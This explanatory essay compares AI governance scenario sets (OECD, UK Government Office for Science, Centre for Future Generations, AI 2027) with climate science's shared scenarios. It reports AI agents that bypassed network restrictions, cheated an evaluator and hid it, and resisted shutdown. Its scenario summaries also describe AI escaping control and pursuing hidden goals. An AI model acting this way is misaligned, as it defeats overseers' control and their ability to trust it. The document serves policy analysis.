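# Scenario libraries for AI governance built by independent scientific bodies

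## What is a scenario library, and does AI governance have one?

A scenario library is a public, up-to-date collection of descriptions of possible futures. Its scenarios share a format, and each comes with its assumptions, data and a record of earlier versions. Governments use such libraries to plan for conditions they cannot predict but can describe in outline. Climate scientists have worked from shared scenarios since the early 1990s. AI governance has no such library. It has only separate sets of scenarios, such as the British government's and the four in the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. A new UN scientific panel could build a library but has not yet done so.

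Scenario planning began as a way to think about nuclear war. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American military research institute RAND, wrote out ways such a war might unfold so that officers could reason about something with no precedent. Planners at the oil company Shell brought the technique into business, and their work on a possible oil shock, shortly before the one in 1973, made it famous.

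### One development in three forms

"Scenario", "forecast" and "projection" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. One measurement shows the difference. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. Agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal using software tools. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's body of 40 experts, cited a study in which this horizon doubled every four to seven months. By November, METR had reported a faster doubling, about every 3.6 months, and a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

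A **projection** is a computed outcome that holds only if certain assumptions hold. Here the computation is short. If the horizon starts at 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = 27 \times 2^{t/d}.$$

With $d = 4$, the horizon doubles six times in the two years to November 2028 and reaches about 1,730 hours, most of a working year. With $d = 7$, it reaches about 290 hours, or seven working weeks. At METR's recent rate, it reaches about 2,700 hours. One can do these calculations without predicting which rate will hold, or whether any of them will.

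A **forecast** is a statement of what someone expects to happen, usually with a probability. "There is a 40% chance that a public model will have a horizon above 1,000 hours by November 2028" is a forecast (the 40% is invented). The forecaster has to account for everything that could speed up or slow down the trend, from chip supply to regulation, and anyone can check the outcome when the date arrives.

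A **scenario** is a coherent description of how things could develop under stated assumptions, not a prediction. One scenario might assume that developers keep finding enough electricity and training data, and that the four-month doubling continues. In this scenario, companies hand agents whole projects by late 2028. Safety testers cannot finish watching a model work through its longest tasks before the developer releases the next one. Ministries find that their rules assume a human checks each step. The 1,730 hours are this scenario's projection, but its consequences are more useful to a planner. A second scenario could start from the opposite assumption. In "Plateau", a scenario from *Advanced AI possible futures* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, a shortage of data limits progress and AI settles into useful but narrow applications.

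A scenario can become outdated even if it was never meant as a prediction. In CFG's plateau scenario, the first signs of a plateau appear in 2026, but in July of that year the UN Panel found that improvement had not slowed and might be accelerating. Planners can still use the scenario to ask what a plateau would mean, but they would have to move its dates.

### Pathways and events

The examples so far are pathway scenarios, which follow broad developments over years. Climate researchers work mainly with this kind, because warming and the effects of energy policy accumulate over decades. Emergency planners work mainly with event scenarios, which describe a single incident in enough detail to rehearse the response. These planners need to know who has the authority to act in the hours and days of an incident, and what those people will lack.

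AI governance has uses for both, as an incident from 2026 shows. The UN Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* concerns agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating on cybersecurity tasks between May and July. No human directed the agents' individual steps. The agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of those run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

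An event scenario could make that incident somewhat worse, for example by placing the second company in another country and having it run a service that hospitals depend on. Officials could then rehearse who orders the shutdown and who calls the other government. A pathway scenario would describe how common such incidents become by 2030 if agents improve at the present rate and monitoring does not. Planners need some estimate of this before they can judge how severe an event to rehearse.

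### What a library adds to a report

A scientific report can contain scenarios without being of much help to anyone who wants to compare them. The economic chapter of the Panel's preliminary report is a good illustration. The Panel gathered the main estimates of what AI will do to the economy and observed that they span an order of magnitude:

| Estimate | Quantity | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | AI's contribution to total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) | Ten years |
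| 5–7% | Rise in gross domestic product | Ten years |
| Roughly tenfold | Rise in output under full automation, with labour's share of income falling towards zero | None stated |
| 1.2% a year, or 1.9–2.0% if AI grows rapidly | Total factor productivity in the United States | By 2030 |

The rows measure different things over different periods, so their spread is a poor guide to how far economists disagree. Even the last row is ambiguous, because the Panel describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity in the main text and as productivity growth in a footnote, and those are different quantities.

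A library would give such studies a common format and shared assumptions. One team could model wages and another electricity demand from the same numbered scenario, and readers could compare the results. The survey in the table's last row suggests how this would help. Its respondents gave estimates for common scenarios of AI progress, so the researchers could separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its effects, which the other three rows don't allow. The great majority of the disagreement was over how labour markets would absorb the same AI progress.

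The other addition is a version history. A government that wrote its plans in July 2026 around a doubling time of four to seven months would want to know in November that METR's latest figure fell outside that range, and which of its plans relied on the old range. It could not get this from an annual report for months. The Panel already does something similar on a small scale. On the web page for its September brief, it promises to post updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones beneath.

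If every ministry plans from the same few scenarios, a mistake in the underlying assumptions affects all their plans. That seems a reason to publish the assumptions and keep revising them rather than to go without a shared library, though it also counts against a small one.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions about AI, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act. The UN Panel calls this the evidence dilemma, and its report gives many examples. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Once models score close to the maximum on a test, it can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Developers choose most of the safety data that governments receive, and some models can recognise when someone is testing them.

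Evidence on social effects arrives even later and is not always consistent. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show effects near zero. The Panel attributes this difference to the countries' different institutions, which is plausible. If so, a labour ministry in a third country can learn little about its own case from either study.

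A clearer example came in the summer of 2026. On 1 July the Panel warned that AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, citing laboratory cases. By then, OpenAI's agents had been breaking out of their restrictions since May. On 21 September, in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

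The Panel considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable. It proposes better measurement through harder and more realistic tests, methods for inspecting what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. These provide evidence about existing systems sooner. Scenarios help with a different part of the problem, because officials can use them to decide before the evidence arrives how they would respond to different findings. For example, a regulator might decide in advance to require outside testing once agents can work unsupervised for a month.

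This eases the dilemma but does not resolve it. A scenario is not evidence that anything will happen, so a ministry that acts because a description was vivid is acting without waiting for evidence. Acting early also wastes money and forgoes benefits if the future described never arrives.

### The UN Panel and its calendar

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Panel's main duty, according to its *FAQ*, is to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain every year. It may also issue thematic briefs on subjects it chooses, but it does not prescribe policy. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and at their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected computer scientist Yoshua Bengio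 and journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke takes up the open question of whether such a body can satisfy both scientists and governments.

The members had less than four months to write their first report. They released it on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for all member states that met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. They called it preliminary, and in the accompanying press release the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) scheduled its first comprehensive report for 2027. The brief on the OpenAI incident followed on 21 September. The next fixed date is May 2027, when the second Global Dialogue meets in New York. The next annual report will inform that meeting, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

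Bengio also leads a separate and older project, the International AI Safety Report, which deals with the risks of general-purpose AI. Advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback on the 2026 edition (Bengio, 2026), which endorses no particular policy. Over 100 independent experts wrote its 220 pages, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing from the British security institute BISI. The UN Panel cites the Safety Report as a source. The two projects do similar work, but only the Panel has a standing mandate from the General Assembly.

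### What the Panel has written about the future

The preliminary report has a short passage headed "Possible future artificial intelligence trajectories". It consists of four bullet points. In the first, the Panel describes the start of an era of agents and hybrid systems, in which a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data hampers steady progress. The other three cover successive periods:

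- In the short term, the Panel lists larger foundation models (the broadly trained systems behind most current applications), mainstream use of reasoning models, and early agents that handle real-world tasks.
- In the medium term come models capable of causal reasoning, coordinated networks of agents, AI combined with robotics, mature tools for interpreting models, and established governance frameworks.
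- The long term brings self-organising and self-improving agents, exponential acceleration, AI as an economic actor, and convergence with quantum computing and biotechnology.

By the definition above, these three periods are not a set of scenarios, because they form a single line of development. The Panel mentions the shortage of energy and data but includes no branch in which it stalls progress. It also gives no dates. Early agents were already in use when the report came out, and the Panel places self-improvement in the long term even though it notes elsewhere that developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. Without dates or indicators (measurable signs of which way events are moving), a reader cannot tell whether the world is ahead of this trajectory or behind it.

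A less obvious difficulty is that the medium-term future already includes "established governance frameworks." To learn what a policy would achieve, analysts need a policy-free baseline, a scenario that leaves out the policies they want to test. Governments therefore can't use this future as a baseline for testing those frameworks.

Readers can also easily mistake the passage for a forecast. The reporter Olivia Le Poidevin wrote that the Panel "foresees" self-improving AI embedded more deeply in the economy, although the Panel called this only "possible" in its heading. The Panel is partly responsible for the misreading, because its members wrote unconditionally in the summary that opens the same chapter that the field is advancing towards agent networks and "ultimately, self-improving systems".

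The Panel is more careful in its September brief, where it separates what the incident showed from where the same mechanisms might lead in more capable agents, and declines to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. But the brief covers only one incident and one kind of risk. At the end of September 2026 the Panel's website listed only these two publications. The Panel has said it plans briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and financial markets. None of the planned briefs is a scenario set, although the Panel expects, in its executive summary, that its later analysis will "chart the trajectories" of AI.

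## Which AI scenario sets already exist?

Three sets of AI scenarios are detailed enough for a government to plan with: the OECD's four scenarios of February 2026, the five in the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), and the five in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. A fourth well-known work, *AI 2027*, is a single story with dates. These works draw on some of the same evidence and even on consultations with some of the same people. But they use different scales, starting points and definitions, so the same AI can fall under "progress continues" in one set and resemble "progress accelerates" in another.

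### How fast AI improves

The OECD's scenarios differ in how capable the best AI systems become by 2030, and in little else.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Software tasks they complete half the time | Capability scores (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much as in 2025; people must prompt and check them closely | 4 hours | 2–3 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for well-defined tasks | 2 days | 2–4 |
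| Progress continues | Do many month-long professional tasks under high-level direction | 24 days | 3–4 |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks; robots still lag | Over a month | 4–5 |

The scores use the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a trial scale for comparing AI with people, on which 5 is roughly human level. The nine indicators are language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (monitoring one's own reasoning) and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. Progress is uneven, so in the "progress slows" scenario the language score rises to 4 while physical manipulation stays at 2. The 2030 scores are illustrative, not computed.

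The OECD projected the task lengths. For software, it started from a measured length of 137 minutes, which had been doubling every seven months, and varied the doubling time. In "continues", the doubling time stays at seven months. In "slows", each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in "accelerates", each comes 10% faster. In "stalls", the length plateaus at twice the measured value.

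The acceleration has an odd consequence. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the last, then $n$ doublings take

$$T_n = 7\,(1 + r + \dots + r^{n-1}) = 7\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r} \text{ months.}$$

With $r = 0.9$, this sum never exceeds 70 months, so the formula implies that AI would complete infinitely long tasks within six years. The OECD avoids this by stopping at one-month tasks, because it considers task length a poor measure beyond that. The date is still very sensitive to $r$. The OECD calculates that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if each came 3% faster. It calls its 10% figure "relatively arbitrary", and ministers who are told "by 2030" should be told this too.

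The OECD interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and its expert group on AI futures reviewed the drafts. The specialists expected levels of performance within the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, but all of them thought a wide range plausible. The OECD gives no probabilities. It concludes that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios or their eight variants, which range from AI as a narrow tool to superintelligence.

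That conclusion rested on evidence up to October 2025, and part of it no longer holds. The 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026 is more than six times the figure in the "stalls" scenario, though the comparison is rough because METR used newer tasks. If the recent rate that METR measured continues, public models would pass the two days in the "slows" scenario in about three months, more than three years earlier than projected.

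The 2026 International AI Safety Report includes the four scenarios in a section on capabilities by 2030. It describes each scenario, explains how it could come about and gives a historical parallel. The parallel for "stalls" is the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960, and the parallel for "accelerates" is the falling cost of DNA sequencing. This version omits the capability scores, the variants and the full table of task lengths. The OECD says its paper contributed "empirical foresight" to the report's safety assessment. The section uses the scenarios only to show how wide the range of possibilities is and to argue for contingency planning. It does not estimate how any particular risk would differ between scenarios.

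The Government Office for Science has three capability trajectories:

- If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. It still writes nearly all code, and in fields where a computer can check the answer it completes tasks that would take an experienced person days.
- If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. It can take on projects of a month or longer.
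- If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, because automated AI research feeds on itself.

There is no stall here. Even the lowest trajectory ends with systems much more capable than those of 2026.

### What else changes

Capability is only the first of six critical uncertainties in the Government Office for Science set, which experts helped to choose and combine. The others are distribution and model access (how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and who can use their systems), security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on all six:

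| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score means a good outcome for security but a bad one for labour displacement, so the total of a row is not meaningful. Slow Burn's access score is also inconsistent, at 2 in an annex and 3 in the scenario itself.

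In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 slows growth, employers give AI little autonomy, and job losses stay within a few sectors. Open Frontier has the same capabilities but far more competition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, nearly catch up with closed ones. This makes AI cheap and leaves countries less dependent on the United States. It also lets criminals automate cyberattacks that last for weeks, and some AI systems escape their operators' control and evade shutdown.

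The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios share the middle trajectory. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment is stable and economic growth returns to early-2000s rates. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, British firms automate much of the work that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers they replace find new jobs. Unemployment reaches recession levels while profits flow abroad. In Take-Off, the leading system acquired hidden goals during training. It controls critical infrastructure because its American developers, in a race with China, dismissed warnings.

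The middle pair is the most instructive for a labour ministry because both scenarios have the same capability score, and something else must explain the difference in employment. But the Government Office for Science changed all five other scores at once, so a reader can't tell how much of the unemployment comes from faster adoption and how much from market concentration. The set also has no scenario in which AI is both very capable and secure, since the only one that scores 5 for capability scores 1 for security.

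The Centre for Future Generations organises its scenarios by whether AI-automated research brings rapid progress or capabilities level off, and by whether one developer dominates or several compete. This gives five scenarios, each with two endings: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present the same five in *Advanced AI* as an aid to decisions under deep uncertainty.

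Plateau has two endings, which depend on the result of a huge training run in 2027. If the new model disappoints, investment collapses and AI becomes an ordinary, widely available tool. If it succeeds, a rival releases the weights of a similar model within months. Outsiders remove that model's safeguards by December, and hackers use it to overwhelm retailers and local governments.

The stories are based on nine yes-or-no parameters with explicit thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations counts AI research as automated once agents can make the whole process at least three times faster. It counts a multilateral safety agreement only if the agreement is binding and covers at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China. These thresholds are crude, but people with very different views could still agree on whether one had been met. They would find it harder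 to agree on whether adoption deserved a score of 3.

### A single story with dates

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, presents one main storyline rather than a range of futures. It follows a fictional American company month by month as its AI systems take over coding in early 2027, then AI research, and surpass humans in general ability by the end of the year. The story splits only near the end, when the company either races ahead or slows down.

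AI 2027 presents its writers' best guess, which places it somewhere between a scenario and a forecast. Its dates and detail made it easy to picture and gave critics specific claims to dispute, but they also made it hard to revise. By the end of 2025, the writers expected coding to be fully automated a few years later than in the story. The story still has 2027 in its title, and someone who reads only the story can't tell that the estimate has changed.

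The supporting research is easier to reuse. For example, the Centre for Future Generations generally used the *AI 2027* analysis of available computing power as an upper limit when it estimated the largest possible training run in each of its scenarios.

### The sets side by side

| | OECD | Government Office for Science | Centre for Future Generations | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Intergovernmental body; a working paper, not its official view | Part of the UK government; not a statement of policy | Think tank | Small non-profit group |
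| Horizon | 2030 | 2030, with notes to 2040 | 2029 to 2032, depending on the ending | Late 2027, with endings that run on |
| Scenarios | Four, with eight variants | Five | Five, with ten endings | One, with two endings |
| What varies | AI capabilities | Six critical uncertainties | Nine yes-or-no parameters | A decision to race or slow down |
| Policy | A possible cause of faster or slower progress, unspecified | UK policy left out, other countries' included | Included, for example as a treaty | Included |
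| Probabilities | None | None | None | In separate forecasts |
| Data | Scores and task lengths, with the method | Scores; economic assumptions in words | Yearly estimates of training compute and research automation | Supporting forecasts, including compute |

The three sets agree that progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. They also agree that AI speeding up AI research is the most likely route to a sudden acceleration, and that very capable AI by around 2030 is plausible enough to plan for.

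This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the sets share contributors and sources. Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD paper and commented on the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, and the Government Office for Science thanks him as an outside expert. Two members of the *AI 2027* team also advised the Centre. The OECD interviewed Bengio, whose Safety Report then reprinted the OECD's scenarios. The OECD and the Government Office for Science both used METR's measurements. If those measurements overstate what AI can do in ordinary workplaces, both sets have the same error.

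### Same words, different assumptions

The OECD and the Government Office for Science both have a scenario in which progress "continues", and they describe nearly the same AI but disagree on whether it reaches human level. In both, AI completes month-long projects, needs people to set the direction, and learns through stored notes and periodic retraining. The OECD scores such systems at 3 or 4 on every indicator, which is below human level. In the Government Office for Science's scenario, they match the average person at most cognitive tasks and can automate most of what a remote worker does. The International AI Safety Report uses the phrase "human-level remote workers" only for the scenario "progress accelerates".

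The two bodies' capability scores also can't be compared directly, although both use a scale of 1 to 5. The OECD's scale is fixed to human ability, so its superintelligence variant goes above 5. The British scale covers the plausible range for 2030, and a 1 already means AI better than today's. A British 1 is therefore well above an OECD 1 and close to an OECD 3 or 4.

"A month" is ambiguous too. The OECD caps its projections at 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which is every hour in a calendar month. A working month is about 170 hours. The 24 days in "continues" are also 24-hour days, equal to more than three months of full-time work. The British scenarios include no conversion into hours. The difference matters because, starting from METR's latest figure, even a seven-month doubling time would bring public models to a working month by the middle of 2028.

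The success rate can change the answer just as much. The International AI Safety Report projects that, at the current rate of progress, AI will complete software tasks lasting "multiple days" by 2030. In the report's "progress continues" scenario, the tasks last a month. The first figure is for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, while the OECD's task lengths assume 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the OECD gives 217 minutes at 50% and 26 minutes at 80%, so the threshold alone can change the task length by a factor of about eight.

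Different starting dates can make figures seem to conflict even within a single document. In the same section, the International AI Safety Report states that the computing power behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 and that it could grow roughly 3,000-fold. Both figures fit fivefold annual growth, the first over three years ($5^3 = 125$) and the second over five ($5^5 = 3{,}125$). In the British report, METR's time horizon rises from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling about every three months, but an annex gives a doubling time of seven months.

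The slowdown also begins at different times, after 2025 in the OECD scenario and after 2028 in the two British ones. In the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, computing power for the largest training run at first grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off, the fastest scenario. Both rates are below the fivefold annual growth that the Safety Report treats as the recent trend.

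Policy assumptions are the hardest to determine. The Government Office for Science presents its set as a baseline free of UK policy, but in Augmented Growth the Five Eyes countries, which include the UK, have already agreed on shared safety standards. British officials therefore have no baseline in that scenario for testing such standards.

### What the sets leave out

These scenario sets leave out a plausible future in which AI becomes very capable but law, habit and cost keep most organisations from using it much. The Government Office for Science itself points to this gap. Of its five scenarios, every one with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. The OECD mentions that rapid technical progress could coincide with slow adoption, but does not develop the idea. This may be the most important case for a finance ministry to add, because in it better AI need not lead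 to higher growth or unemployment.

The main sets also contain little about developers choosing to build a different kind of AI. In the OECD's variant, AI remains a narrow tool because more general systems fail to work. In the Tool AI Pathway, from the non-profit Foresight Institute, people deliberately develop powerful systems with limited agency and try to get most of the benefits that way. A regulator would want to compare these two futures, because policy could bring about the second.

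None of the main sets contains an event scenario that officials could rehearse. *AI National Security Scenarios* is closer to what security officials need, but it still describes a range of possible futures and their implications. It came from a project that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, co-hosted with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office.

The geographical gap is larger, as all of these works come from Europe and North America. Comparable sets from China, India, Africa or Latin America are hard to find, at least in English. People from those regions have had some part in the existing sets. The OECD interviewed a computer scientist in Chile and received comments from the delegations of Brazil and India, and the Centre for Future Generations thanks Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, for contributing experts. But commenting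 on a draft gives less influence than choosing the questions. In the British scenarios, China is mainly a rival or a supplier, and the economic effects described in detail are those on the United Kingdom. Kenya's government would find little about what happens to a country that exports call-centre work, has few data centres and buys all its AI from abroad.

### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

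A government planning from the OECD's "continues" scenario would expect AI that is below human level on every indicator, while one planning from the British "Transformation Economy" scenario would expect recession-level unemployment. The two governments could therefore want very different international rules for AI agents.

Officials could probably work out why the two sets differ on capability. Both refer to METR's time horizon, so officials could compare them after settling on a success rate, a number of hours in a month and a starting date. Any remaining gap would be a real disagreement about how fast AI is improving. Checking dates could clear up another apparent dispute. The OECD treats a stall as plausible, while the UK's Government Office for Science states that capabilities will keep increasing. But the UK office was still consulting sources in May 2026, seven months after the OECD's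 evidence ends.

If the second government used the scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, the comparison would be harder. The Centre's test is whether AI makes the whole research process three times faster, while in the British middle trajectory AI automates "a large proportion" of AI research. Suppose AI does a share $p$ of the work in almost no time and the rest takes as long as before. The process then becomes $1/(1-p)$ times faster, so a threefold speed-up requires $p$ to be at least two-thirds. "A large proportion" could mean more or less than that, so the two governments might hold identical views of the technology and still give opposite answers to the Centre's question.

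They could not tell whether they agree about unemployment. The OECD scenarios contain no assumptions about employment, which means they neither contradict nor support the British figures. The first government may believe that firms will adopt AI slowly, or that displaced workers will find other jobs, or it may never have considered the matter. Its choice of scenario would look the same in each case.

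## How did climate science build shared scenarios?

Warming depends on population, incomes, energy technology and climate policy as well as on atmospheric physics, so two climate studies could disagree for many reasons, and readers could not easily tell which ones applied. AI scenario sets have the same problem now. After about two decades of work on common scenarios, climate researchers decided to describe society and warming separately and combine them in a grid. They had earlier tried a simpler design, whose shortcomings explain much of what they did next.

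### Storylines and markers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, at first produced its own scenarios, publishing sets in 1990 and 1992. An evaluation in 1995 found that knowledge had advanced since the second set, for example about the income gap between rich and poor countries and emissions of sulphur, which cools the climate. In 1996 the IPCC's plenary ordered a replacement.

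More than 50 people from 18 countries wrote the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES, 2000). They began with four storylines about the world up to 2100, which differ in whether regions converge or develop separately and whether people put economic growth or the environment first. In the A2 storyline, for instance, regions keep their local identities, new technology spreads slowly and the population reaches 15 billion. In B1, regions converge, economies shift towards services and clean technology, and the population peaks and then falls to 7 billion.

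Climate models require numerical inputs, so six teams quantified the storylines with integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy and land use to calculate emissions. The teams produced 40 scenarios, 26 of which used common figures for population and economic output. For the other 14, the teams interpreted the storylines in their own way. The IPCC had asked for this variety. Its terms of reference ruled out a single official model, and in 1997 it advertised in scientific journals for outsiders to take part.

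Few climate modellers could run 40 scenarios, so the SRES team chose one "marker" scenario for each storyline, the one it thought best reflected that storyline. The markers received the closest scrutiny, but the team considered them no more likely than the rest. It gave no probabilities and named no central scenario. It also left out the outlying "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios in the literature.

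In June 1998 the IPCC released draft marker scenarios so that climate modellers could start work before governments approved the report. Governments approved it in March 2000 at a session in Kathmandu, where the IPCC also added two illustrative scenarios to the four markers. The two scenarios assume nearly the same population and fast economic growth, but one relies on fossil fuels and the other turns to other energy sources, so comparing them isolates the effect of energy technology.

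Researchers ran into two limits of SRES. The IPCC had excluded climate policy from all 40 scenarios, so researchers could use them as baselines but had none for studying emission cuts. The IPCC also warned users not to combine the population from one scenario with the economy from another, since the result might be inconsistent. Someone who wanted to compare the same warming in two different societies therefore had to look for scenarios whose emissions happened to match.

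### Starting in the middle

Under SRES, climate modellers had to wait for energy modellers to calculate emissions, and researchers who study the impacts of warming had to wait for the climate modellers. In 2006, when the IPCC stopped commissioning scenarios, researchers began to organise a new set themselves. More than 150 of them met in the Netherlands the next year and agreed on a different order of work, which they published in 2010. They would first choose several levels of warming influence for the end of the century. Climate modellers could start from those levels immediately while other teams worked out what kinds of society might lead to them.

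The warming influence is radiative forcing, the change since pre-industrial times in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. Scientists measure it in watts per square metre (W/m²). Four energy-modelling teams each supplied one "representative concentration pathway", or RCP, with its forcing in 2100 as its name. van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues (2014), in *A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research*, describe them as follows:

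| Pathway | Greenhouse gases in 2100, as parts per million of CO₂ | Forcing in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 1,350 | Still rising |
| RCP6.0 | 850 | Stabilising |
| RCP4.5 | 650 | Stabilising |
| RCP2.6 | 450 | Declining |

Forcing was a good choice because energy modellers can calculate it from emissions, and climate modellers can use it to calculate temperature and rainfall. It also doesn't imply a particular kind of society, so researchers could vary the two separately. The SRES team had already found that very different worlds can have similar emissions, and van Vuuren and colleagues cite later evidence that, in scenarios with climate policy, population and economic growth correlate very little with forcing.

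Forcing is a global average, though, and local conditions can differ. The RCP teams all assumed that countries tighten their air-pollution laws as they grow richer. In one of the societies that researchers later described, countries introduce such laws slowly and enforce them badly. Combining that society with an RCP climate projection gives it cleaner air than its storyline implies. Van Vuuren and colleagues left open how much such mismatches matter compared with other uncertainties.

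### Five societies with no climate policy

*A new scenario framework for climate change research* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2014) set out the social half of the design. The SRES storylines had started from causes, such as globalisation, and followed them forward, whereas O'Neill and colleagues started from the outcomes that climate researchers care about and worked back. They asked what would make it hard for a society to cut its emissions (mitigation) and to cope with warming (adaptation). For example, abundant coal makes mitigation harder, and badly built coastal housing makes adaptation harder because the same rise in sea level does more damage to it.

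This gave them four corners and a centre to fill, one for each Shared Socioeconomic Pathway (SSP):

| Pathway | Mitigation | Adaptation | The world it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Easier | Easier | Less inequality, efficient use of energy, 7 billion people in 2100 |
| SSP2, Middle of the Road | Medium | Medium | Trends continue much as before |
| SSP3, Regional Rivalry | Harder | Harder | Nationalism, slow growth, 12.6 billion people in 2100 |
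| SSP4, Inequality | Easier | Harder | A rich, connected minority with clean technology and a poor, exposed majority |
| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled Development | Harder | Easier | Fast growth, good schools and heavy use of coal, oil and gas |

SSP4 best illustrates the benefit of working backwards. O'Neill and colleagues found no counterpart to it among the SRES storylines, so researchers might have missed it if they had kept to the old method.

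All five SSPs describe societies that develop without new climate policies or damage from climate change, though they include policies with other aims, such as energy security and clean air. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such futures may not be plausible. They left out new climate policies and climate damage so that other researchers could add a carbon tax or a flood and measure the difference. An SSP is therefore only one part of a scenario, which is why climate researchers call it a pathway.

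O'Neill and colleagues also planned the work in two stages. "Basic" SSPs would contain just enough detail to tell the five worlds apart and provide inputs for global models. Specialists could later add "extended" versions for a region or an industry. O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues published the full storylines in *The roads ahead* (2017).

### The scenario matrix

The matrix has a column for each society and a row for each level of forcing. Without added climate policy, each society reaches a different level in 2100. The main versions reach about 5 W/m² in SSP1, 6.5 in SSP2 and 7.2 in SSP3 (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017, *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas*). Modellers have to add policy to move a society to a lower row.

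A third set of assumptions covers that policy. It specifies when countries start to cooperate and how far they control emissions from farms and forests. In SSP1 the whole world cooperates from 2020. In SSP3, richer regions join a global scheme between 2020 and 2040 and poorer ones between 2030 and 2050.

Researchers can read down a column of the matrix, where society stays the same and warming decreases, to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage avoided. They can also read along a row, where warming stays about the same and society changes, to see how much of the harm from a heatwave comes from poverty rather than temperature.

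The cost differences between columns partly reflect policy assumptions, which Riahi and colleagues chose mainly to reinforce the difficulty each society was meant to have. Cutting emissions is expensive in SSP3 partly because its storyline has high emissions and partly because the modellers assumed slow, patchy cooperation.

Six teams filled the matrix. Their instructions are in Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated Assessment Modeling of Shared Socio Economic Pathways*, along with a list of who had run what. Updated with the 2017 results, the numbers of teams that produced a scenario for each cell are:

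| Forcing in 2100 (W/m²) | SSP1 | SSP2 | SSP3 | SSP4 | SSP5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new climate policy | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6.0 | – | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3.4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2.6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

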